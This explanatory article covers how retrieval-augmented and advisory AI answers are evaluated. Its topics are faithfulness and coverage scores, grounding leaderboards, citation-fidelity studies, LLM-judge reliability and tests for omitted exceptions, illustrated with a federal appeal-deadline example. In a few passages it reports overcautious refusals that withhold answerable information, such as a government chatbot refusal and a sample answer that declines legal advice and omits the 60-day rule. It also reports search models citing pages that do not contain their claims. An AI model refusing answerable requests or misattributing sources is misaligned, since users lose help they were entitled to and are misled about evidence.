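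People who get no answer may ask a general-purpose model instead. The Open Data Institute tested such models on more than 22,000 synthetic questions about British public services. Most answers were accurate, but some were badly wrong. Llama 3.1 8B wrongly gave a court order as a requirement for adding an ex-partner's name to a child's birth certificate. Qwen3-32B gave a small charity the standard tax return deadline without requesting its legal form, which determines both the return it must file and the date. According to the Government Digital Service, GOV.UK Chat is more accurate on government questions than widely used consumer assistants. If GOV.UK Chat refuses a question that its guidance could answer, the user may therefore turn to a less reliable source.

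## How faithfulness is scored

The Government Digital Service had people assess GOV.UK Chat's answers against its publishing standards. No operator can do that for every answer, so developers use software to compare answers with the retrieved text, which usually produces a faithfulness score. This score is good at exposing invented claims, but an answer can get a perfect score and still give someone the wrong deadline.

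### The standard procedure

The score builds on the usual check, in which a language model splits an answer into claims and a checker decides whether the retrieved text supports each one. The score is the share of claims that pass:

Faithfulness = supported claims / all claims in the answer

The checker can be an entailment model or an LLM judge. An entailment model takes a passage and a claim and estimates the probability that the passage supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither. An LLM judge is a general-purpose language model prompted to make the same decision. It costs more to run, but it can give reasons for its decision.

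RAGAS, a toolkit that Es and colleagues introduced in 2023, made the formula popular. It used a language model for both the splitting and the checking, so developers could score a system without human labels. Developers could later test their checkers on RAGTruth, a collection of nearly 18,000 answers in which people had marked the unsupported words.

The formula treats contradicted and unsupported claims alike. *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Jenkins and Cardei, 2026) distinguishes them by searching for evidence for and against each claim. One of the paper's test claims is that fewer than 40,626 coronavirus cases had been confirmed by 10 February 2020. One version of a Wikipedia paragraph gives 40,625 cases and another gives 40,627. A checker that searches only for support will find the first version and pass the claim, whereas the paper's method returns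 both.

At the 90% setting, their method is guaranteed to return at least one passage that supports the claim at least 90% of the time, provided the retrieved text includes one. The same applies to passages that refute the claim. The guarantee holds only if new claims resemble the ones used to set the method up. When Jenkins and Cardei switched to a different dataset, the method fell short of its target by up to 12.7 percentage points. The guarantee also doesn't cover the final verdict, whose accuracy depends on the entailment model.

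Splitting an answer into claims can also introduce errors. Suppose an answer contains the sentence "You have 30 days" and the splitting model rewrites it as "The deadline for civil appeals is 30 days". This turns a statement about the user's case into a general rule. The retrieved text supports the general rule, so the checker passes a claim that wasn't in the answer.

### Scoring the appeal answer

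In the truncation example, the court's assistant kept three chunks: one with the 30-day rule, one on what counts as entry of judgment and one on criminal appeals. Suppose the first chunk also tells people to file the notice with the district clerk. The user, who lost to the Department of Veterans Affairs, gets this answer: "You have 30 days from the entry of judgment to file your notice of appeal with the district clerk."

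| Claim | Support in the retrieved text |
|---|---|
| The user has 30 days | Yes, first chunk |
| The period runs from the entry of judgment | Yes, first chunk |
| The notice goes to the district clerk | Yes, first chunk |

The answer scores 3/3, or 100%, although the user has 60 days. The checker made no mistake, because the exception never reached the context.

Coverage starts from a list of points that a good answer to this user must contain, and measures the share that the answer gets right. A lawyer might list five:

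1. The user has 60 days, because a federal agency is a party.
2. The period runs from the entry of judgment.
3. The notice goes to the district clerk.
4. A timely motion for a new trial restarts the period.
5. The court may extend the time if the user asks within 30 days after the deadline and shows excusable neglect or good cause.

The answer contains the second and third points, so its coverage is 2/5, or 40%.

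Now suppose the model had the same three chunks but answered "60 days" from general knowledge and got the rest of the sentence right. Faithfulness falls to 2/3, because no retrieved text supports the figure, while coverage rises to 3/5. An operator who compared the two systems on faithfulness alone would choose the one that gives the wrong deadline.

Coverage has its own weakness because it counts every point equally. An answer with all the points except the first would score 80% but leave the user without reliable information about how long they have. An operator can fix this by marking some points as essential and failing any answer that omits one.

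### What the other measures add

Three more measures are in common use. Context precision is the share of retrieved chunks that are relevant to the question. Here it is 2/3, because the chunk on criminal appeals is irrelevant. Some versions also give credit for ranking relevant chunks first. They average the precision at the position of each relevant chunk, which here gives (1/1 + 2/2) / 2 = 1. The retriever gets a perfect score on this version even though it missed the exception.

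Context recall is the share of the required points that the retrieved text supports. The three chunks support only the second and third points, so recall is 2/5.

Answer correctness compares the answer with a reference answer. A common version counts the claims that the two share (TP), the claims that only the answer makes (FP) and the claims that only the reference makes (FN). With the five points as the reference, the 30-day answer scores

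F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) = 4 / (4 + 1 + 3) = 0.5

Some toolkits combine this with a measure of how similar the two texts are. That works poorly for deadlines, because "you have 30 days" and "you have 60 days" are almost the same sentence.

| Measure | What it compares | The 30-day answer |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Claims in the answer with the retrieved text | 3/3 |
| Coverage | Required points with the answer | 2/5 |
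| Context precision | Retrieved chunks with the question | 2/3 |
| Context recall | Required points with the retrieved text | 2/5 |
| Answer correctness | The answer with a reference answer | 0.5 |

Recall and coverage are most useful together because they show where a condition was lost. If both are low, as here, the exception probably never reached the model, and the operator should check chunking and ranking. If recall is high and coverage is low, the model received the exception but left it out of the answer.

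An operator can calculate faithfulness and context precision without knowing the right answer. For the other three measures, someone must know that the exception exists and applies to this user. If that person writes "30 days" as the reference answer to a general question about civil appeals, the wrong answer will pass all five measures.

This probably explains why vendors tend to quote faithfulness scores, but even faithfulness often goes untested. *Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, August 2026) reviewed 157 studies of RAG systems in health care. Only 41 (26.1%) tested faithfulness or grounding, and 47 (29.9%) tested retrieval separately from the final answer.

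### Two public leaderboards

FACTS Grounding applies a stricter rule than the formula. A response passes only if every claim that needs support has it, so one unsupported claim in twenty is enough to fail. Google DeepMind (2024) launched the benchmark with 1,719 examples, each consisting of a document, a request and an instruction to the model.

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes the current version, which dates from December 2025. This version keeps the original prompts, with documents of up to 32,000 tokens from fields such as medicine, law and finance. It replaces the three original judges with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 and averages their scores. According to Google DeepMind (2025), the data science platform Kaggle runs the tests and keeps some examples private.

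A response can easily be faithful by being vague, so the judges also reject responses that avoid the request. For example, they would reject a response that says only that a company "faced challenges" when the user asked why its revenue fell in the third quarter. The 30-day answer would easily pass this check because it addresses the request. The benchmark also gives the model the whole document, so it can't detect errors caused by truncation.

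In December 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest score, 74.2%. GPT-5 scored 69.6%, Gemini 3 Pro 69.0%, Claude 4.5 Opus 62.1% and OpenAI's o3 36.2%. By March 2026, GPT-5.2 led with 76.17%, according to a newsletter by Doroshenko. Those models are no longer the leading ones.

The scores depend heavily on the judges. LLM Stats' *FACTS Grounding* lists a score of 87.8%, self-reported by Google, for a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro on the benchmark's first version. The released model scored 74.2% on the same prompts under the new judges. Some of the 13.6-point drop may come from changes to the model, but it is still a good reason not to compare scores across versions.

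A separate part of the FACTS suite, on questions about images, scores coverage as well as errors. For each question, people listed the essential facts, and a judge checked whether the response included them and whether it contradicted anything. Gemini 3 Pro covered the essential facts in 68.4% of its responses and avoided contradictions in 57.3%. GPT-5 covered them less often (59.9%) but avoided contradictions more often (64.7%), so the two measures can rank models in opposite orders. The coverage check is also lenient for advice, because Cheng and colleagues set the threshold at half of the essential facts in their validation.

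The other leaderboard belongs to Vectara, a company that sells RAG software. Each model summarises a private set of articles, and Vectara's detection model, HHEM, gives every summary a score from 0 to 1. A summary that scores below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. CodingFleet's *AI Model Hallucination Rates 2026* (2026) reports a May 2026 snapshot in which the rate was 9.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 10.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 12.0% for Claude Opus 4.7, so the smaller Claude model did better than the larger one.

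Vectara's test includes no user questions, so it can't show whether a model would apply the right rule to the wrong person. Its detector is also imperfect. Tamber, Bao and colleagues write in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* that Vectara's team developed a second benchmark because of the limits of current detectors.

### CiteTrace

Both leaderboards give the model the text it works from. In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested models that search for their own sources. For their dataset, CiteTrace, released in May 2026, they took 11,200 question titles from 28 Stack Exchange communities, including those on law, medical sciences and personal finance. Between 26 March and 9 April 2026, they put every question to ten search-augmented models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Perplexity. They then downloaded the cited pages and had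 GPT-4o mini compare each page with the passage that cited it, which was at most two sentences long. After exclusions, this gave 761,495 passage-page pairs.

The judge placed each pair on a five-level scale:

| Level | Relation between the passage and the cited page | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 5. Supported | The page contains the claim | 61.2% |
| 4. Amplified | The page contains a weaker or narrower claim | 7.1% |
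| 3. Contradicted | The page concludes the opposite | 1.1% |
| 2. Misattributed | The page has related content but doesn't make the claim in that context | 6.1% |
| 1. Fabricated | The page doesn't contain the claim | 24.5% |

The overall fidelity failure rate was 30.6%, counting only the two lowest levels as failures. It ranged from 12.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 44.9% for GPT-5 mini. Citations to pages that conclude the opposite of the claim they are meant to support do not count as failures. Including them would raise the rate only to 31.7%, but they are among the most dangerous errors in advice.

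Level 4 covers lost qualifiers and other kinds of exaggeration, so lost qualifiers account for at most 7.1% of citations. Claims that the judge couldn't find on the page at all were more than three times as common. This is evidence against lost qualifiers being the main way cited answers mislead.

The 7.1% figure is weaker evidence about dropped exceptions. The judge has instructions to treat a summary that "omits details" as supported, and to accept a citation of one valid aspect of a page. If a page gives a 30-day rule and a 60-day exception, a passage that reports only the rule could well be rated level 5. The figure therefore measures sentences that are visibly stronger than their source, but can't show how often an answer left out a condition from elsewhere on the page.

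#### Faithful to the wrong page

Seo and colleagues also scored how suitable each source was, using a fixed table of subjects and types of publisher. An official page on medicine gets 5 and a personal blog on medicine gets 1. Overall, 27.1% of citations went to unsuitable sources. For sources on medicine, law and finance, the figure was 38.3%.

The models that did well on source suitability tended to do badly on fidelity, and vice versa. GPT-5 had the lowest rate of unsuitable sources (8.0%) but failed on fidelity in 42.3% of its citations. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed on fidelity least often but cited unsuitable sources 30.1% of the time. In one case, a user asked why they should avoid exercise after giving blood, and the cited passage matched its source almost word for word. That citation would get full marks for faithfulness, even though the source was a fitness app's blog.

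The trade-off is a pattern among five companies and probably not a general law. Anthropic, Google and Perplexity had nearly the same rate of unsuitable sources (30% to 32%), but their fidelity failure rates ranged from 12.9% to 31.9%. So a company can apparently improve fidelity substantially without choosing worse sources.

#### Reasons to doubt the 30.6%

The researchers did not have the text that the models had read, so they downloaded the pages separately. They retrieved 58.3% of the addresses, which covered 63.2% of the citations. Many of the missing pages were PDFs or blocked automated visitors. The software kept only the first 50,000 characters of each page. If a model took a claim from beyond that point, or from an older copy in a search index, the judge would label an accurate claim "fabricated".

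Seo and colleagues describe their failure rates as conservative lower bounds. That is plausible for suitability, because forums and blogs were the hardest pages to download, but less convincing for fidelity, because text missing from a downloaded page can only make a citation look worse.

Some of the claims labelled "fabricated" are also sound inferences. In one of the paper's own examples, GPT-5 cites a page from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention for the statement that about 99.4% of people infected with Covid-19 did not die. The page never gives that percentage. But it estimates 921,000 deaths among 146.6 million infections, and

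1 − 0.921 / 146.6 ≈ 99.4%

A reader could check this on a calculator. The paper acknowledges that the model did the calculation itself, but the citation gets the lowest score. The share of such cases in the 24.5% is unknown.

The comparison between companies is also a problem because the researchers extracted the text to be scored in different ways. For OpenAI, xAI and Perplexity, they took the last two sentences before each citation marker, which may include a claim from another page. For Anthropic, they took the "cited_text" field, which in Anthropic's search interface normally holds an excerpt from the source, not the model's own words. If the researchers scored this field as they describe, they were largely comparing web pages with themselves, and the Claude models' low failure rates are little evidence of how faithfully Claude reports what it reads. The near-verbatim passage about giving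 blood is consistent with this explanation.

In that case, the 12% to 13% of Claude's citations that failed would mostly reflect differences between what the search tool returned and what the researchers downloaded, and other companies' figures probably contain similar errors. The trade-off would still hold, because OpenAI has the most fidelity failures and the fewest unsuitable sources even with Anthropic left out. However, the ranking is not a sound basis for choosing a model for an advisory service.

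### How well the judges agree with people

Developers usually validate a judge by having people label a sample and counting how often the judge agrees. Three people labelled each of 200 pairs from CiteTrace, and GPT-4o mini matched the majority on 90.5% of them. Some agreement would happen by luck, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for it:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

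Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For GPT-4o mini it was 0.858, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on about a third of the pairs. This strong agreement shows that the judge follows the rubric. Because the human raters used the same rubric, it doesn't show whether the rubric catches a missing exception.

The FACTS judges did much worse. Cheng and colleagues compared them with human ratings of 320 responses. Their published rates imply that people rated 252 of the responses as grounded and 68 as ungrounded, which makes it possible to work out the counts:

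| Judge | Ungrounded responses caught, of 68 | Grounded responses wrongly failed, of 252 | Agreement with people | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33 | 42 | 76% | 0.31 |
| GPT-5 | 46 | 69 | 72% | 0.32 |

A judge that passed every response would agree with people 79% of the time, more often than either of these. Plain agreement is a bad measure when most responses are good, so Cheng and colleagues chose their judges by a score that weights good and bad responses equally. The imbalance is more extreme in Jenkins and Cardei's main test, where 803 of the 804 claims with a single right verdict were supported, so software that always answered "supported" would score 99.9%. They warn readers not to use that figure to compare methods.

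The two kinds of error in the table partly cancel out when averaged over many responses. On this sample, the judges would have passed about 70% of responses on average, while people passed 79%. The leaderboard can therefore give a rough idea of a model's overall performance. The judges are less useful to an operator who wants to block individual bad answers, because Gemini 2.5 Flash let through more than half of the ungrounded responses.

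The task probably explains much of the difference from CiteTrace. A FACTS judge has to find one bad claim anywhere in a long response, while GPT-4o mini had only two sentences to consider and was told to ignore minor additions. An advisory service that checks whole answers has a task more like the one in FACTS, so it would do better to check one claim at a time. It also needs a separate test for omissions, which judges often miss.

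Few developers publish enough for outsiders to make such comparisons. Of the 41 health care studies in the review by Zhao and colleagues that used an LLM judge, 15 reported any measure to control its biases. People evaluated answers in 94 of the reviewed studies, but only 26 of those reported how well the evaluators agreed.

### How reliable the human labels are

This kind of validation treats the human labels as the truth. In *Averaging Bias*, published in August 2026, Zhang, Feng and Zhou tested whether people who label whole summaries apply the rule that benchmarks assume, which is that a summary is faithful only if every sentence is. If one sentence in a three-sentence summary is wrong, the sentence scores are 1, 1 and 0. The strict score is the minimum, 0, but the average is 0.67, and someone who goes by their overall impression may well label the summary faithful.

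Five open models scored every sentence in four collections of summaries that people had already labelled. In two collections, the human labels correlated better with a summary's average sentence score than with its lowest for all five models. In the other two, this was true for three of the five. The clearest result came from HaluEval, a collection of 20,000 summaries, where the largest model's correlations were 0.47 for the average and 0.39 for the lowest score.

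Errors by the model acting as judge could also explain this pattern. A single mistake can turn the minimum from 1 to 0 but changes the average only a little, so an unreliable judge would make people seem to be averaging even if they weren't. Zhang and colleagues checked for this by having an annotator label 492 sentences. Every model's error rate was low enough for their statistical argument to hold. Still, the correlations were 0.47 or less, so neither rule predicts the human labels very well.

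For more direct evidence, the researchers picked out summaries that people had labelled faithful but in which all five models had flagged a sentence. These were 2% to 40% of the summaries labelled faithful, depending on the collection. An annotator checked 78 of the flagged sentences against their sources and confirmed that 61 were unfaithful. Some errors were trivial, such as stray menu text from a web page, but others were invented content or wrong names. People also sometimes accepted individual sentences that contained an unsupported claim.

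If the people who rated the 320 responses in the FACTS table were also forgiving of one error in a long text, then some of the 42 and 69 responses counted as wrongly failed by the judges did contain an unsupported claim. In that case, the judges may be better than their kappa suggests, and the human pass rate of 79% may be too high.

Tuning an automated judge to match human labels on whole answers is risky, because the judge may then pass an answer that contains one unsupported sentence. In advice, that sentence may be the one that states a deadline. It is safer to have people label each claim separately, with the retrieved text beside it, and to fail the answer if any claim the user might act on lacks support.

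## Testing for what an answer leaves out

Checking an answer claim by claim against the source can catch a wrong figure but not an omission. To find an omission, a checker has to start from the source, work out what the answer should have included, and then look for it in the answer.

### Finding deleted lines

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 language models on a version of this task easy enough for a simple program to solve every item. Each model received a document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines deleted, and had to list the missing lines. The documents were poems, number sequences and code changes. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash with extended reasoning, averaged 71.2 out of 100 on a score that falls when a model misses a deleted line or lists one that is still there. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, also with reasoning, averaged 69.6.

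The same models found added text easily. When the researchers inserted stray lines instead of deleting lines, the three models they tested scored about 99.5 on poems and at least 86.2 on code changes. Their scores on deletions were 56.9% lower on average.

Fu and colleagues suspect that models miss omissions because of the attention mechanism, which lets a model relate each word it processes to other words in its context. A deleted line leaves no words to attend to. In support of this, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average score without extended reasoning rose from 66.9 to 83.3 when each gap had a marker. But the marker also shows the model where to search, which weakens this evidence. Markers aren't a practical fix for advice, since anyone who could place one would already know what was missing.

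All 14 models are now old, but a test with pictures suggests that newer ones still have some of this weakness. In *MissingBench-Verified* (2026), nine models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, noticed that an essential part was missing from an edited image 40% to 70% of the time, compared with 98% for people.

### Missing facts in clinical notes

Sebastian Fox and colleagues studied a more realistic task in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, from August 2026. Software now drafts notes of medical consultations, and an LLM judge often checks the draft against the transcript. They tested whether such judges notice when a fact is missing from the draft. Fox lists an address at Composo, a company that builds AI evaluation tools, and the team designed one of the two methods that worked best. They have released their test pairs and prompts, so others can check the results.

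The team needed notes with a known gap. It couldn't use clinicians' notes as the standard, because all 98 it audited differed from their transcripts in at least one material way. So the team listed the facts in each transcript, repaired the note until it contained them, and made flawed copies of the repaired note. This produced 500 pairs of repaired and flawed notes. The flawed copy lacked a fact in 298 pairs and had an added or altered fact in the other 202. The consultations were simulated.

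They then built eight judges by combining three choices:

- The judge checks only that the transcript supports the note, or also checks that the note is complete.
- It answers yes or no, or gives a score from 0 to 10.
- It answers once, or eight times with the results combined.

All eight used the same GPT-family model without extended reasoning. The main measure was how often a judge scored the flawed note below its complete twin, with ties counting as half:

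D = (pairs with the flawed note lower + ½ × tied pairs) / all pairs

A coin flip would give a D of 0.5. The eight judges scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered content, but between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions. The best judge on omissions scored the flawed note lower in 43% of pairs and gave both notes the same score in 41%, so its D was 0.43 + 0.41/2 ≈ 0.63.

Even 0.63 overstates how well a judge would do in real use, where it has no complete version of the same note for comparison. When given single notes, the same judge flagged 8.3% of those with an omission and 6.5% of the complete ones. Another judge flagged 42.3% of notes with an omission, but also 32.1% of complete notes.

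### Why asking differently did not help

Fox and colleagues tested whether telling a judge to look for omissions helps, using the production judge whose instructions exclude omissions from its list of errors. Deleting the exclusion lowered detection slightly, from 16.4% to 13.1%, but adding an instruction to report omissions raised it to 25.6%. This improvement didn't come with more false alarms, as the judge wrongly flagged 12.1% of complete notes throughout, but it still missed about three in four omissions.

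Asking the judge eight times and taking a vote raised D by only 0.036 on average. Voting cancels random mistakes, but it can't help much if the judge misses the same gap every time.

The team also used GEPA, a program that repeatedly rewrites a prompt based on its errors. GEPA's version of the best of the eight judges gained 0.004 on held-out consultations. Another GEPA prompt told the judge to list the transcript's facts and then check each one. It did badly at first because the judge couldn't follow the instruction without room to reason. With a reasoning budget, the same prompt became one of the study's two successful methods. An operator who tests prompts without a reasoning budget could therefore discard one that would work with it.

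A judge can't easily answer "Is anything missing?" without knowing what to look for. Both successful methods replace that question with many specific ones, such as "Does the note record the penicillin allergy?", which are much easier because the judge only has to search for one thing at a time.

The team's own method is a pipeline of separate steps:

1. A model lists the clinically important facts in the transcript without seeing the note. There were about 39 per note.
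2. Another step removes weak or duplicate facts and grades the rest by severity.
3. The judge checks whether the note contains each fact.
4. The system flags the note if any fact graded critical is absent.

The other method, the GEPA prompt, has a model list and check the facts in a single call and return a score. The system flags any note that scores below 10 in at least two of three runs.

| | Pipeline | Single prompt |
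|---|---|---|
| Notes with an omission that it flagged | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Complete notes that it wrongly flagged | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Notes missing a critical fact that it flagged | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| What the reviewer gets | The missing fact and its severity | A score |

The list alone explains only part of the gain. When the researchers gave an ordinary judge the list but still asked for one overall score, D rose from 0.57 to 0.63. With a separate verdict on each fact, D reached 0.79. How the system combines the verdicts also matters, because one missing fact among 38 barely changes an average. At the same rate of false alarms, the rule about critical facts caught 20.6% of omissions, while an average caught 7.6%.

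A stronger judge may work with a simpler setup. When the team switched to a Gemini model, a judge that simply scored support and completeness caught 19% to 21% of notes with an omission, with a false alarm rate of 0.9% to 3.6%, which is not far behind the pipeline. The Gemini model could also reason before answering, so the comparison doesn't show whether the model or the reasoning made the difference.

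Both methods miss most omissions. If 100 of every 1,000 notes lacked an important fact, the pipeline would flag about 25 of them, along with about 24 complete notes. The single prompt would flag about 37 of the incomplete notes and 56 complete ones. A flag is a good reason to reread a note, but a note that the pipeline did not flag would still have about an 8% chance of an omission, only slightly below the 10% chance before the check.

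The error rates also depend on which notes are tested. On 261 notes from commercial products, the rate of wrongful flags rose to 22.4% for the pipeline and 44.2% for the single prompt. Some of those flags may be right, because the panel that cleared the notes could have missed something. Even so, an operator would have to set its own thresholds using its own documents.

#### Facts that survive elsewhere

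Neither method reliably detected omissions when the note restated the fact elsewhere. Of the 57 such notes, the pipeline flagged none and the single prompt flagged four.

In 55 of the 61 such pairs in the whole collection, the surviving mention was under a different heading, where someone looking up that part of the record might not see it. Advice can fail in the same way. GOV.UK Chat's answer about the winter fuel payment opened with an unqualified no and only later suggested checking the threshold. A test that only looked for a mention of the threshold would pass that answer. To catch the problem, the test would also have to check whether the condition appears next to the conclusion it limits.

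### From notes to advice

The study by Fox and colleagues is about clinical note-writing, not RAG. The judge of a clinical note has the whole transcript, but in an advisory service the retrieved text may already be missing an exception before the model answers. A list of facts drawn from that text will lack the exception too, so the checker should build its list from the full rule or page.

A note should also record nearly everything of clinical importance, but an answer should contain only what this user needs. A checker that required every provision of Rule 4 would flag any answer that left out the rules for prisoners. Extending the pipeline's rule from "critical" facts to less important "supporting" ones caused a similar problem. Detection rose to 59.0%, but the pipeline then flagged 35.7% of complete notes.

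DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, tested language models as judges of answers to patients, which is closer to advice. They measured the AUC, which is the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen incomplete answer below a randomly chosen complete one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance. Llama 3.3 70B, OpenBioLLM-70B and GPT-5 Mini scored between 0.49 and 0.66. To catch 90% of incomplete answers, clinicians would still have had to review at least 90% of all answers.

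When the judges and clinicians both called an answer incomplete, they fully agreed on what was missing only about a quarter of the time. In one case, the clinician wanted a warning about weights that could drop on the abdomen, while the judge's feedback called for one about conditions such as pre-eclampsia. Counting that as agreement would overstate the judge's accuracy. A developer who followed its feedback would add the wrong warning by the clinician's standard.

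This study can't show whether a checklist from clinicians would fix the problem. Judges that used one reached an AUC of 0.85 to 0.93, but another model had used the same checklist to decide which answers counted as complete, so high agreement was almost guaranteed.

### Changing a fact in the source

Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, propose a test that changes one fact in the source and measures how this affects the likelihood of a fixed summary, instead of asking a judge whether a fact is present.

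For a summary S of T tokens and a source X, the average log-probability that a language model gives each token is

ℓ(S | X) = (1/T) Σ log p(sₜ | X, s₁ … sₜ₋₁)

The researchers then replace one fact to get an altered source X′, leave the summary alone, and calculate the difference:

Δ = ℓ(S | X) − ℓ(S | X′)

Suppose the source gives 60 days for agency cases and the altered version gives 90. The answer "You have 60 days, because the Department is a federal agency" conflicts with the altered source, so its likelihood should fall and Δ should be large. "You have 30 days" should be about as likely as before, because it doesn't use the figure that changed. A small Δ therefore suggests that the answer left out the altered detail.

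On 80 pairs of meeting summaries, with up to three altered versions per fact, the method had an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 across four open models. The best method that compared only the texts reached 0.64. Changing an unrelated fact gave almost no signal, so the method responds to the fact in question.

But it is also sensitive to wording. In one example, replacing "simple" with "straightforward" in the source reversed which summary appeared to cover the fact. With one altered version per fact, the AUC was 0.71 to 0.78. After the researchers subtracted the effect of harmless paraphrases, it fell to 0.59 to 0.62, which is too low to rely on for advice.

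The word "dependence" also overstates what the method measures. The models that calculated the likelihoods had not written the summaries, so Δ shows how closely a summary matches a fact, not whether its writer used that fact. An operator also needs access to token probabilities and must choose which fact to change, so an operator who doesn't know about the agency exception won't test for it.

### Checking a claim against the law that applies

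A legal answer can state a rule and still leave out the reason the rule doesn't apply. In a 2026 ICML position paper, Taranukhin and Shwartz propose to evaluate this through "legal warrant". They define warrant as a relation W(c, a, k) between a claim c, an authority a such as a statute or case, and a legal context k. The context includes the jurisdiction, the court, the date, the stage of the case and the kind of user.

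An authority warrants a claim if it exists, supports the claim, applies in that context, is current, and has the legal status that the answer gives it. Rule 4(a)(1)(A) exists, is current, and sets a 30-day period, but it doesn't warrant "You have 30 days" for someone who lost to the Department of Veterans Affairs, because Rule 4(a)(1)(B) governs that case.

Evaluators give each pair of claim and authority one of seven support labels. For the appeal question, they might look like this:

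| Label | Example |
|---|---|
| Direct support | "The period is 60 days when a federal agency is a party", citing (B) |
| Inferential support | "Your deadline is 30 June", citing (B) and the rule on counting days |
| Partial support | "You have 30 days", citing (A) |
| Contradiction | "Agency cases have a 30-day period", citing (B) |
| No address | "You have 60 days", citing a page about appeal fees |
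| Out of scope | A deadline for this federal case, citing a state court's rules |
| Unsettled | A definite answer on a point where the authorities conflict |

"Partial support" is the most useful label for finding dropped exceptions. A checker with only the labels "supported" and "unsupported" could easily pass the 30-day claim, because the source contains the figure.

#### Choosing how to respond

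The support labels apply to claims that the answer makes, so they can't catch an answer that says too little. Taranukhin and Shwartz therefore judge separately whether the system chose the right kind of response. It can do one or more of six things:

- answer the question;
- narrow the answer to what the law supports;
- ask for a missing fact;
- warn about a likely and harmful mistake;
- correct a false premise;
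- abstain from a particular conclusion.

One of the paper's sample answers to the appeal question declines to give legal advice, mentions the federal appellate rules and suggests a lawyer. Every statement in it is warranted, but it fails on response because it leaves out the 60-day rule. A good answer would qualify the ordinary 30-day rule by giving the 60-day period for agencies. If the user hadn't named the other party, it would ask who that was.

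The framework treats some mistakes as worse than others. An answer that states an unsupported deadline as settled law gets no credit for its response, whatever else it does well. Claims also carry weights according to the harm they could cause:

Weighted error = total weight of the unwarranted claims / total weight of all claims

For example, suppose an answer has nine correct background claims and one wrong deadline. If every claim counts equally, the error is 10%. If the deadline has a weight of 10 and each other claim has a weight of 1, the error is 10/19, or about 53%.

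#### What the pilot shows

To try out the labels, Taranukhin and Shwartz wrote six prompts and three answers to each. One answer applied the usual rule, one refused broadly, and one gave only what the law supported. The 18 answers contained 42 pairs of claims and authorities. All 18 passed the checks that their sources existed and were on topic. Only seven passed the response check: the six written to give only what the law supported, and the usual-rule answer to a question where the usual rule applied.

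These numbers don't measure how often real systems fail, because the researchers wrote the bad answers to fail in known ways and didn't test any deployed system. The pilot does show that the labels can be told apart, since an answer can cite a real and relevant rule and still fail on warrant, or make only warranted claims and still fail on response. Whether independent lawyers would assign the same labels is still untested.

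The researchers also say that the extra work of adding warrant labels would be harder to justify if the labels rarely led to a different verdict on a system than existing measures do. They suggest testing this with 20 to 50 prompts and answers from several public systems.

### Changing only the opposing party

An operator could use two of the six prompts straight away as a pair. The first is the familiar question about the Department of Veterans Affairs, where the deadline is 30 June. The second is identical except that the opponent is a private company. The user then has 30 days, and because the thirtieth day is Sunday 31 May, the deadline moves to Monday 1 June.

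| System | Against the Department | Against the company | Passes the pair? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "30 days" | Wrong | Right | No |
| Always answers "60 days" | Right | Wrong | No |
| Always refuses | Unhelpful | Unhelpful | No |
| Uses the opposing party | Right | Right | Yes |

A test with only the Department's case would pass a system that always answers "60 days", even though the other user could lose the chance to appeal by relying on that answer. On a test with many such pairs, a system that ignores who the opponent is gets 50% if each question is scored separately, but 0% if it has to get both questions in a pair right.

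The two prompts should be identical in every other respect. Otherwise, a change in the answer could come from the wording, which is a problem with the patient and doctor versions in *IatroBench*. Another useful test makes a change that shouldn't matter, such as replacing one private company with another. If the system then gives a different deadline, it is reacting to something other than the law.

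To find the cause of a failure, the operator can run each pair twice, once with the system's own retrieval and once with both (A) and (B) supplied. If the system fails only in the first run, the exception probably never reached the model.

Similar pairs of prompts could differ in whether someone filed a motion for a new trial, or in whether a parent's adjusted net income is £100,000 or £100,001. Taranukhin and Shwartz recommend near-miss versions of every prompt that change the date, place, party or stage of the case. This method needs no LLM judge when the answer is a date or a yes or no, but it tests only the facts that someone thought to change.

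### Who decides what an answer must include

Every test in this section needs someone to decide which facts matter. Taranukhin and Shwartz count a claim as consequential if the user would plausibly act differently depending on whether it is true, which is close to the definition of a material omission. For the public, they apply this test by considering what a reasonable layperson might do, and for lawyers, by considering whether the statement would need an authority in a memo or brief.

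The wording of a scoring standard can matter more than who applies it. In *IatroBench*, Gringras compared two ways of scoring the same medical answers for harmful omissions. One gave an answer a perfect score if it offered the patient a workable way forward. The other also checked the answer against a physician's list of six to eight critical actions. The first method found no harmful omission in 477 (86.6%) of the 551 answers where the second found one.

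Two physicians who used the first standard agreed with the LLM judge about as closely as they agreed with each other, so a better judge wouldn't have closed the gap. The second method is open to doubt because Claude Opus 4.6 applied it and was also one of the models tested. Still, the difference is easy to see in the appeal example, where "Ask the court clerk about your deadline" offers a way forward but leaves out the deadline.

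Having a model write the list of required facts would take little work, but the model may leave some out. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked models to pick out every item that met a specification, such as every word on a list that has a double letter. The models were much better at judging one item than at producing the complete set, and their main error was leaving items out. When models reviewed lists with planted mistakes, they noticed wrong additions six to seven times as often as missing items.

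Letting a model reason first nearly eliminated the gap where a short rule defined the set, but no short rule defines what an answer about appeals has to contain. If one model writes the list of required facts and another reviews it, the review may make the list worse by removing more facts than it adds. A person who sees a neat list of five points may also not think of a sixth. It would be safer for an expert to write their own list before looking at the model's.

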